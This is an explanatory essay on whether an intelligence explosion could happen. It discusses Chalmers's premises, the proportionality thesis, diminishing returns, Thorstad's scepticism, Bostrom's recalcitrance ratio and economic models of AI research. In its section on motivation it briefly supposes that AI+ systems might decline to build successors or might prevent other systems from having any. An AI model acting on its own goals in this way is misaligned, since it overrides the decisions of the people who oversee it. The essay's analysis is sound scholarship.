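# What could stop an intelligence explosion: lack of motivation, diminishing returns and energy limits

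## Chalmers's argument and the three kinds of obstacle

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of AI systems creates a more intelligent one. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether such an explosion will happen. Part of the debate is about possible obstacles: people or AI systems might decline to build the next system, improvements might become harder to find, or chips, electricity and money might run short.

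The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine.

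Many writers call the same process "the singularity", a word that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. Some use it for any technological change too fast to predict, and others for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers uses it only for Good's process. His paper *The Singularity* (2010) breaks Good's paragraph into premises, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to say which step fails.

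### Three premises and a proviso

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
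3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist before too long unless something prevents it, which he calls a defeater. He deliberately kept the time limits loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, although he thought "within years" was a reasonable reading for the later steps. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

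Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with an argument about the brain. If the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then human-level AI is possible. He also pointed to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on his article, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. One problem with that argument is that any creature able to ask how easily evolution produces intelligence must live somewhere it did so, however rare that may be.

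The second premise depends on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents who get better at it don't get geniuses. Machine learning seems extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm and train for longer, so a human-level system built this way would probably have a smarter successor soon.

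By "defeater", Chalmers means anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. He chose this narrow meaning because, if the word covered anything that prevents superintelligence, his argument would conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A nuclear war that wipes out the chip factories counts as a defeater, and so does a law against building AI+ that people obey. But if AI+ turns out to be no better than people at designing AI, the third premise is false, because the ability that a defeater would block doesn't exist.

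This rests on the principle that someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. If an ability goes unused, the reason is therefore either motivation or circumstances. Chalmers separates motivational defeaters, where those able to build the next system do not want to or someone prevents them, from situational defeaters, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources.

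### The proportionality thesis

The third premise describes Good's explosion. Its crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The thesis leads from AI+ to AI++ as follows. Suppose a team of human researchers scores 1 for intelligence, and the best system they can build, AI1, scores 1.1. By the proportionality thesis, AI1 is also at least 10 percent better than the team at designing AI. The team's best product scored 1.1, so AI1's best product, AI2, must score at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. AI2 is in turn at least 10 percent better at design than AI1, so its own best product scores at least 1.33. The same reasoning applies to every generation, so if every system builds the best successor it can, generation n scores at least 1.1 to the power n. Chalmers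 suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible threshold for AI++, which the forty-ninth generation would pass at 10 percent per generation.

The clause "if every system builds the best successor it can" is where "absent defeaters" enters the calculation. Everything else comes from the thesis.

Good's passage leaves the assumption unstated. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers recounts a parody that exposes it, which he heard from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. In the parody, we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but its conclusion is hard to believe. It is doubtful that anyone could train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better than a colleague may well not produce pupils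 who are 10 percent better at teaching. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody needs to explain how designing AI differs from teaching.

The thesis only has to hold within one class of systems, such as a family of architectures, whose members can always build further members, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Whether it holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the repeated 10 percent gains in the same series of machines become equal steps, which shrink as a proportion of the level already reached. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly fit ordinary judgments of what is more intelligent than what.

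Forty-nine generations could also take any length of time, because the thesis doesn't specify how long each step in the rising series takes. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. A related idea is the speed explosion, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If chips double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers are AI systems running on those same chips, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The next takes one, because the designers now work twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years. Chalmers notes that physics prevents the doublings from continuing forever. A speed explosion is also different from an intelligence explosion, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence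 without the other.

### From a formula to three kinds of obstacle

So far the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be measured in both people and machines. Many researchers doubt that such a quantity exists, so Chalmers restates the argument using two abilities, which he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in a system's G makes it at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. His example is programming ability. H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science or making peace. Any level of H must be reachable with enough G, but H need not rise in proportion to G. If both conditions hold, G and H will both explode, as long as the systems that can build the next generation do so.

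Chalmers summarizes this as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Manifesting an ability means using it. If any one of the three is missing, there is no explosion, or at least none that matters to anyone, so each has its own kind of obstacle.

A structural obstacle means that no relevant ability amplifies itself. Humans might already be near an upper limit of intelligence. Or higher levels might exist, but humans are not clever enough to build anything that reaches them, which Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. Or the process might start and then run into diminishing returns, with a 10 percent gain leading to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Manifestation obstacles are the motivational and situational defeaters, where the ability to build the next system exists but nobody uses it.

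Under a correlation obstacle, one ability really does explode, but few others improve with it. Programs might become ever better at writing programs without getting better at settling scientific questions or ending wars. Chalmers regards the strength of the correlation as an open question, and warns that abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines. He replies that the link can be indirect, because G only has to bring with it the ability to create systems with H. A system that is superb at designing AI but poor at diplomacy may still be able to build a good diplomat. He suspects that enough abilities will improve along with G to make any explosion interesting. AI's uneven progress on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones is a present-day example of the worry. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe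 a "growing chasm" between the two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested models on both kinds of task for the November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, describes exponential gains in some abilities alongside weak results on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

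If this gap affects diplomacy but not AI research, the explosion goes ahead and Chalmers's indirect route stays open. If AI research itself requires the kind of judgment that models lack, better coding does not produce a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, and the gap is a structural obstacle.

Some evidence supports the more serious possibility. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested sensible hypotheses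 on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. A run on one of the two questions with a different model and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks that arguments from the gap confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them. He allows that research taste may be improving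 more slowly than most abilities, and research taste is much of what the agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. If Todd is right overall, the gap will delay an explosion by some years but not prevent it.

### Why motivation comes first

Chalmers is inclined to think that manifestation obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds, and he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely of these.

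Neither step rests on evidence that people or machines will be unwilling. Chalmers suggests that most people might turn against building AI or AI+, that governments might use law, money or force to prevent it, and that AI+ systems might not want successors or might keep other systems from having any. He calls all of this possible but doesn't give a probability. He ranks motivation first among the obstacles because he finds the others weaker.

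Of the structural obstacles, Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to the limits set by physics and computation, and he would find it surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach a ceiling. He worries more about diminishing returns, but on balance he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. As noted above, he also expects enough abilities to improve together. He therefore has a prima facie case, one that stands until somebody produces a good objection, for thinking that several abilities will explode if no defeater intervenes. He cannot rule out defeaters such as a global war or a technological accident, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects much the same of money. This leaves unwillingness as the main remaining obstacle.

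Chalmers is tentative about this ranking. He offers no decisive argument against any of the three kinds of obstacle, and he adds that it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters" at all. In effect, he claims that if there is no explosion, unwillingness is the most likely reason, so someone who expects an explosion can still accept the ranking.

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter agreed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he called disinclination the "most (but not very) likely" defeater. His agreement adds only limited support, because Chalmers's 2012 reply lists him among only about four of 26 commentators who wholeheartedly think a singularity likely, so he presumably did not find the other obstacles very strong. Sceptics' views would have been a better test, but Chalmers found that only three of the roughly seven wholehearted sceptics dealt with his argument in any detail, and none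 of the 26 commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

This matters because a ranking by elimination depends on how strong the case is against each option it eliminates. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that no explosion ever happens. She assigns 10 of those points to unwillingness, 4 to structural obstacles, 4 to disasters and shortages, and 2 to weak correlation, so unwillingness is the most likely cause of failure. Then she sees new data on AI research and raises structural obstacles to 30 points. Unwillingness drops to second place, although she has learned nothing new about what people or machines want. Her 10 points for unwillingness should also shrink a little, because unwillingness is a defeater, which by definition blocks an ability that exists, and she is now less confident that the ability exists.

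In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. If that is correct, Chalmers's ranking of the obstacles fails at its first step, and the question of motives hardly arises. By 2012 Chalmers was calling the proportionality thesis the key issue, and said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it and on the structure of "intelligence space", the range of possible minds.

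The ranking also depends on how one classifies the obstacles. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the ability was never there. The line between circumstances and will is similarly unclear. If the electricity for the next generation of AI exists but costs more than anyone cares to pay, that can be called either a shortage or unwillingness. An analyst who counts enough such cases as unwillingness will conclude that motivation is the main obstacle.

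### Stopping, delaying, slowing and capping

Obstacles that people say would "stop" an intelligence explosion would often only delay, slow or cap it. Stopping an explosion means ending the chain of AI generations for good, or keeping it from ever starting, even though further steps are possible. A delay holds the explosion up for a while, after which it runs as it would have done. Slowing it means lengthening the generation time, which is the time one AI generation takes to produce the next. A cap is a level that no number of further generations will get past.

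The earlier example, in which people score 1 and superintelligence begins at 100, can be run through all four. The durations are made up.

| | What happens | When the score reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Each generation takes six months and gains 10 percent | After about 25 years |
| Delay | Governments halt all work for ten years, then allow it again | After about 35 years |
| Slowing | Each generation takes five years | After 245 years |
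| Cap | Gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on | Never: the score levels off at about 1.21 |
| Stop | All work ends for good after ten generations | Never: the score stays at about 2.6 |

The ten-year halt hardly affects Chalmers's argument, because 35 years is still "within decades", though the extra ten years would matter a great deal to a government that wanted time to prepare. Slowing is a bigger problem for the argument. At five years per generation, superintelligence still arrives, but too late for the time limit in the third premise, which is therefore false. Most people would also hesitate to call 245 years of steady improvement an explosion.

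Diminishing returns do not always produce a cap. If each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation's number, the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The score then has no ceiling and will eventually pass 100, but only after around 60 billion billion generations. For practical purposes that process has a cap, so the rate at which gains shrink matters more than the fact that they shrink.

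Physics presumably limits every such process, as Chalmers accepts, so the height of the limit also matters. A limit of a thousand times the human level would leave plenty of room for AI++, whereas a limit of 1.21 times would leave machines only a little better than the people who built them. Even a low limit on intelligence would not by itself limit what machines could do, because their speed and numbers could still grow. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if its algorithms were close to the best possible and no more intelligent successor could follow, he would still count the result as quite close to a singularity.

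## Judging whether each improvement pays for the next

The proportionality thesis requires each generation of AI to be good enough at designing AI to produce another improvement of about the same size. Chalmers has a reply to each of the three structural obstacles that could prevent this: an upper limit on intelligence, a failure of takeoff, and diminishing returns.

### Ceilings and how to get past them

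Chalmers argued that even if intelligence has an upper limit, evolution is unlikely to have only just reached it. Selmer Bringsjord, one of his commentators, proposed a more formal limit based on computability theory, which sorts machines into classes by the problems they can solve at all. No ordinary computer can produce a machine of a more powerful class by computation alone. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class despite their differences in intelligence, and that Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it.

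There may also be lower ceilings, and evolution is a poor guide to those. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same chips. The available training data may also leave out much of what a system would need to learn. A series of neural networks could therefore level off a little above the human level even if far more intelligent minds are possible.

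Chalmers has a partial answer. A process that improves a design in small steps, known as hill-climbing, can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. He thinks this is less likely when a design can vary in an enormous number of ways, since some path upwards probably remains. Designers can also spot a promising region some distance away and jump to it, as an engineer would by giving up neural networks for a quite different kind of system. Chalmers calls this hill-leaping. These points make it plausible that AI would eventually get off a low peak, but they give no reason to expect this within the decades that his third premise allows.

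Chalmers relies mostly on his case for the first two premises to argue that humans can start the process. If people can simulate a brain, they can probably improve on the simulation. He also says the process could in principle begin with a system well below the human level, as long as that system could improve itself. AI already contributes to AI research. Ord's examples include a system that found better methods for training neural networks, another that found a faster way to multiply matrices, and models that help to write the code of their successors. So the feedback loop can begin before AI matches people at everything. Whether each contribution is large enough to produce another of the same size is a separate question.

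### What shrinking gains do to growth

Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than any other structural obstacle. Gains multiply across generations, so after gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the score is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 times its starting value. If the gains keep shrinking, the score levels off when the percentage gains add up to a finite total, and otherwise grows without limit.

This is why the two shrinking series described earlier behave differently. Gains that halve each generation (10 percent, 5, 2.5 and so on) never add up to more than 20 percent, while gains of 10 percent divided by the generation's number add up without limit. The table also includes a series that shrinks even more slowly, with gains of 10 percent divided by the square root of the generation's number.

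| Gain in generation n | First four gains (percent) | Generations to reach 2 | Generations to reach 10 | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every time | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 25 | 49 |
| 10 percent divided by √n | 10, 7.1, 5.8, 5 | 18 | About 150 | About 570 |
| 10 percent divided by n | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 | About 620 | About 6 billion | About 60 billion billion |
| Half the previous gain | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Never | Never | Never |

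Returns diminish in the last three rows, with very different results. Gains that halve each generation never double the starting score. Gains of 10 percent divided by n would take about two trillion years to reach 100, even at one generation per second. But gains of 10 percent divided by the square root of n reach 100 in about 570 generations. At one generation a week, that is eleven years, less than half the 25 years that a constant 10 percent gain takes at one generation every six months. Knowing only that returns diminish is therefore not enough to predict whether growth will stop or how long it will take.

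These series would also be hard to tell apart while they were running, because the halving series and the 10-percent-over-n series both begin with gains of 10 and 5 percent. Ord points out more generally that whether growth runs to infinity in a finite time depends on the whole future course of the process, since weak growth in one stretch can be made up in another. Measurements over a limited period therefore cannot confirm such growth or rule it out unless the forecaster assumes a particular formula. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, and low ones as some evidence against it. Chalmers needs only enough generations to reach superintelligence, so he can ignore what happens at infinity, but those generations are also in the future and cannot be measured yet.

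The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the halving series to argue that Chalmers's argument for superintelligence is unsound. He objected that a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked his definition of the next generation, which only includes systems that improve on their creator by at least a fixed amount. Increases with a minimum size cannot converge on a limit.

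That is correct, but it doesn't help Chalmers much. The definition guarantees that such a series would lead to superintelligence if it existed, but McDermott can doubt that it will exist. He went on to do so, arguing that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that no single method has to last all the way, because more intelligent systems will keep finding new ones. So the disagreement is again about the proportionality thesis.

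Chalmers also argues that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. Ord's mathematics supports the idea that speed matters. Growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date if every generation takes the same time, however large the gain per generation, but even tiny, diminishing gains will get there if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since improvements to some parts of AI take months and improvements to others take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off.

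### Whether better designers build better designers

Chalmers argues only briefly for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next increase well over 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that Turing's design ability was not much greater, yet it led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing of importance.

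Thorstad has two complaints about this example. One is that it is local, covering only a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He accepts that returns were high then, but denies that they will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also complains that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, since his argument works for any ability that amplifies itself. But then Turing's machines would have to be good designers, and it is doubtful that they could design anything. It is also unclear why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small, given what Turing achieved.

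Both complaints seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support. Better examples might now be available, because current AI can do some design work and researchers could check whether a more capable model improves AI by proportionately more. Thorstad's point about locality would still apply to the result. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that a demonstrated rise in the ability to improve AI over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration. The survey treats whether such gains compound as an open problem.

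In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as a form of investment. A system can use its thinking to get more chips, faster chips or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with a nuclear chain reaction. The key number in such a reaction is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

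In the first reactor, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each generation would have been much shorter with the same return.

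Yudkowsky describes three positions on where AI falls. In the "fizzle", each equal step in performance requires exponentially more work. An AI that invests a million units of work in itself gets back the logarithm of a million, which is 6. If it adds those 6 units to the million and tries again, it gets 6.000003, so reinvestment adds practically nothing. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, where people have long reinvested their discoveries and produced roughly exponential growth. Replacing people with machines would speed up this growth, but no single AI would get far ahead of everyone else. In the "explosion", k is far above 1.

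Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion with evidence from human evolution and history. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large cognitive gains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". People also developed everything from agriculture to computers without being able to use these advances to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. He expects an AI's growth to be far steeper than humanity's because an AI could do the equivalent of all three.

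The argument from history is also the best answer to the "teaching explosion" parody. A superb teacher cannot give pupils bigger brains, and Chalmers suspects that returns to teaching would diminish partly because of the brain's limits, which do not constrain AI designers.

The argument from evolution is weaker. Natural selection did not become more intelligent as brains improved, so its record can at most show how hard it was for an unchanging outside process to produce better brains, not how much a better brain helps in designing the next one. The record may also be unrepresentative, for the same reason Chalmers gave his own evolutionary argument a secondary role.

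### Harder problems and more researchers

Even a designer whose brain isn't fixed might run out of good ideas. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are in shallow water and bite easily. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so the wait for a catch grows from minutes to days or weeks.

In the 1950s US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Economists have found a similar decline in the returns to chip research. Thorstad concludes that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so using AI researchers will not remove it. Even a mild decline would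 become very large if it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

The fishing comparison leaves out that discoveries in AI research can add researchers. If a discovery makes AI systems twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, progress speeds up only when each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Even though ideas keep getting harder to find, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory the whole infinite series fits into four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last,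 the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, and progress keeps slowing down.

Ord describes several recent economic models with this structure. These models assume a growing number of AI workers of fixed ability, and he regards them as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Thorstad knows that defenders of an explosion build falling research productivity into their models, and he treats this as a concession to his side. But the drug and crop figures don't show which side of the line AI research is on, because new drugs and crops don't add researchers the way better AI could.

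The calculation assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought treat this as a reasonable default in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a direct reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that copies share the same training and the same blind spots. The commenter argued that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory", and that five instances of a chatbot do not produce ideas that are five times as good.

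Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a talented researcher called Ava who can be copied. A laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people, while every copy of Ava is as good as Ava, can retrain, and can work on a different task. The commenter agreed that a few copies would contribute roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns as the number grew.

In the example above, acceleration continues as long as doubling the number of copies multiplies the research done by more than 1.5. Copies can therefore contribute much less than the same number of independent researchers without stopping the acceleration. How much less depends on how quickly problems get harder, so the two uncertainties have to be settled together.

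### Exponential computing, linear results

Thorstad also argues that more computing power increases intelligence less than people assume. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power but got only linear gains. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can say what that would mean. If exponential growth in computing power produces only linear gains, exponential gains would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

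Whether progress looks linear depends heavily on the scale, as Ord explains with the example of chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in points and exponentially in odds, and neither description is clearly the right one. Percentage scores have a different problem, because they are capped at 100 and can't grow exponentially for long, however fast the underlying ability grows.

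Thorstad's claim that almost any metric shows linear gains at best is no longer true. He anticipated that critics might reject his metrics and invited them to find others that show consistent exponential gains, adding that no plausible ones had appeared. METR's time horizon is now such a metric. It measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person, and Ord describes its growth in recent years as exponential or perhaps faster. Newsroom America also reported exponential gains in some abilities from METR's November 2026 tests.

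But the time horizon does not measure general intelligence either. Ord compares it to the average time between failures of a machine, which becomes infinite once the machine stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one family of computer tasks, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. AI companies also used exponentially more computing power over the same years. The trend therefore shows fast progress without showing that each improvement was enough to produce the next.

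### Bostrom's ratio

The choice of scale also matters in Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

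An AI that did its own design work would apply optimization power in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I squared, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's example of this last case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

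Falling recalcitrance is a surprising assumption, since it means that improvement gets easier as AI advances. Bostrom based it on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposed that better chips and software had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

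Thorstad is right that effort rose, but this weakens Bostrom's case less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over that period, while effort rose eighteenfold. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement, so for hardware it fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his formula still leads to infinity in a finite time.

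Thorstad objects that transistors are not intelligence. If intelligence rises by one equal step with each doubling of transistors, each step required eighteen times as much effort at the end of the period as at the beginning. On that scale, recalcitrance rose steeply, and under the same formula growth eventually slows. The historical record supports Bostrom if intelligence is measured by the number of transistors and Thorstad if it is measured by the number of doublings, but it cannot show which scale is right.

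Bostrom also gave five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three were that engineers could simplify a working simulation of a brain, give an AI a vastly larger library to learn from, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible sources of improvement but sees no reason they would sustain growth beyond an early burst. The other two were that a single clever insight might be enough, and that AI might eventually apply its general reasoning to improving itself. Thorstad dismisses both as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. That criticism was fair when AI self-improvement was only a possibility, but AI systems now run experiments aimed at improving AI, so researchers can begin to measure how much improvement results.

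### How much there is to prove

These objections rest on a heavy burden of proof for the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad defines as sustained exponential or faster growth in the intelligence of self-improving machines, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this is so unlikely at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and that a few suggestive considerations fall well short.

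He illustrates the danger of extending a trend with a 1960 forecast of the world's population. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Population history also contains evidence for the other side. Ord cites a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Thorstad calls this kind of self-reinforcing growth extraordinary, but it lasted for most of human history before it stopped. An intelligence explosion would presumably stop too, so the issue is how far it would get first.

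Thorstad softened his position between drafts. In his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and thought it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he called the assumptions "undersupported" and allowed that others may disagree about the hypothesis. The later wording fits his arguments better, because he has no measurement of how fast returns fall in AI research. He does show that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established that returns will hold up, and he gives general reasons to expect them to fall.

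Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it while being nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

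Ord gives an example of how little might be enough for rapid progress. Suppose AI made AI research ten times faster, and later improvements didn't speed it up any further. A decade's worth of progress would then arrive every year. The slow series described earlier, with one 10 percent gain every five years, would reach a score of 100 in about 25 years instead of 245.

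## Estimating returns to AI research from data

Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on how much more research each doubling of efficiency takes than the last. Economists can measure this before AIs do the research themselves, by comparing how much research people have done over the decades with how much AI has improved.

### The growth equation

Most of these comparisons use an equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was writing about the technology of a whole economy. For AI, the equation is:

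dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power, such as algorithms and training data. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them will try the same ideas or get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

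The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and if it were 0, they never would. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once software is four times as good.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Software grows at a steady rate when growth in R^λ exactly offsets growth in A^β, which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns parameter, r. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). If software doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

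### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so every improvement in software raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

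This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, at which each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. Without duplication, an r of about 1.7 means each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and an r of about 0.63 means it takes three times as much. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the first case to illustrate an explosion and the second to illustrate a "fizzle". They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean one driven by better software alone, with no new chips.

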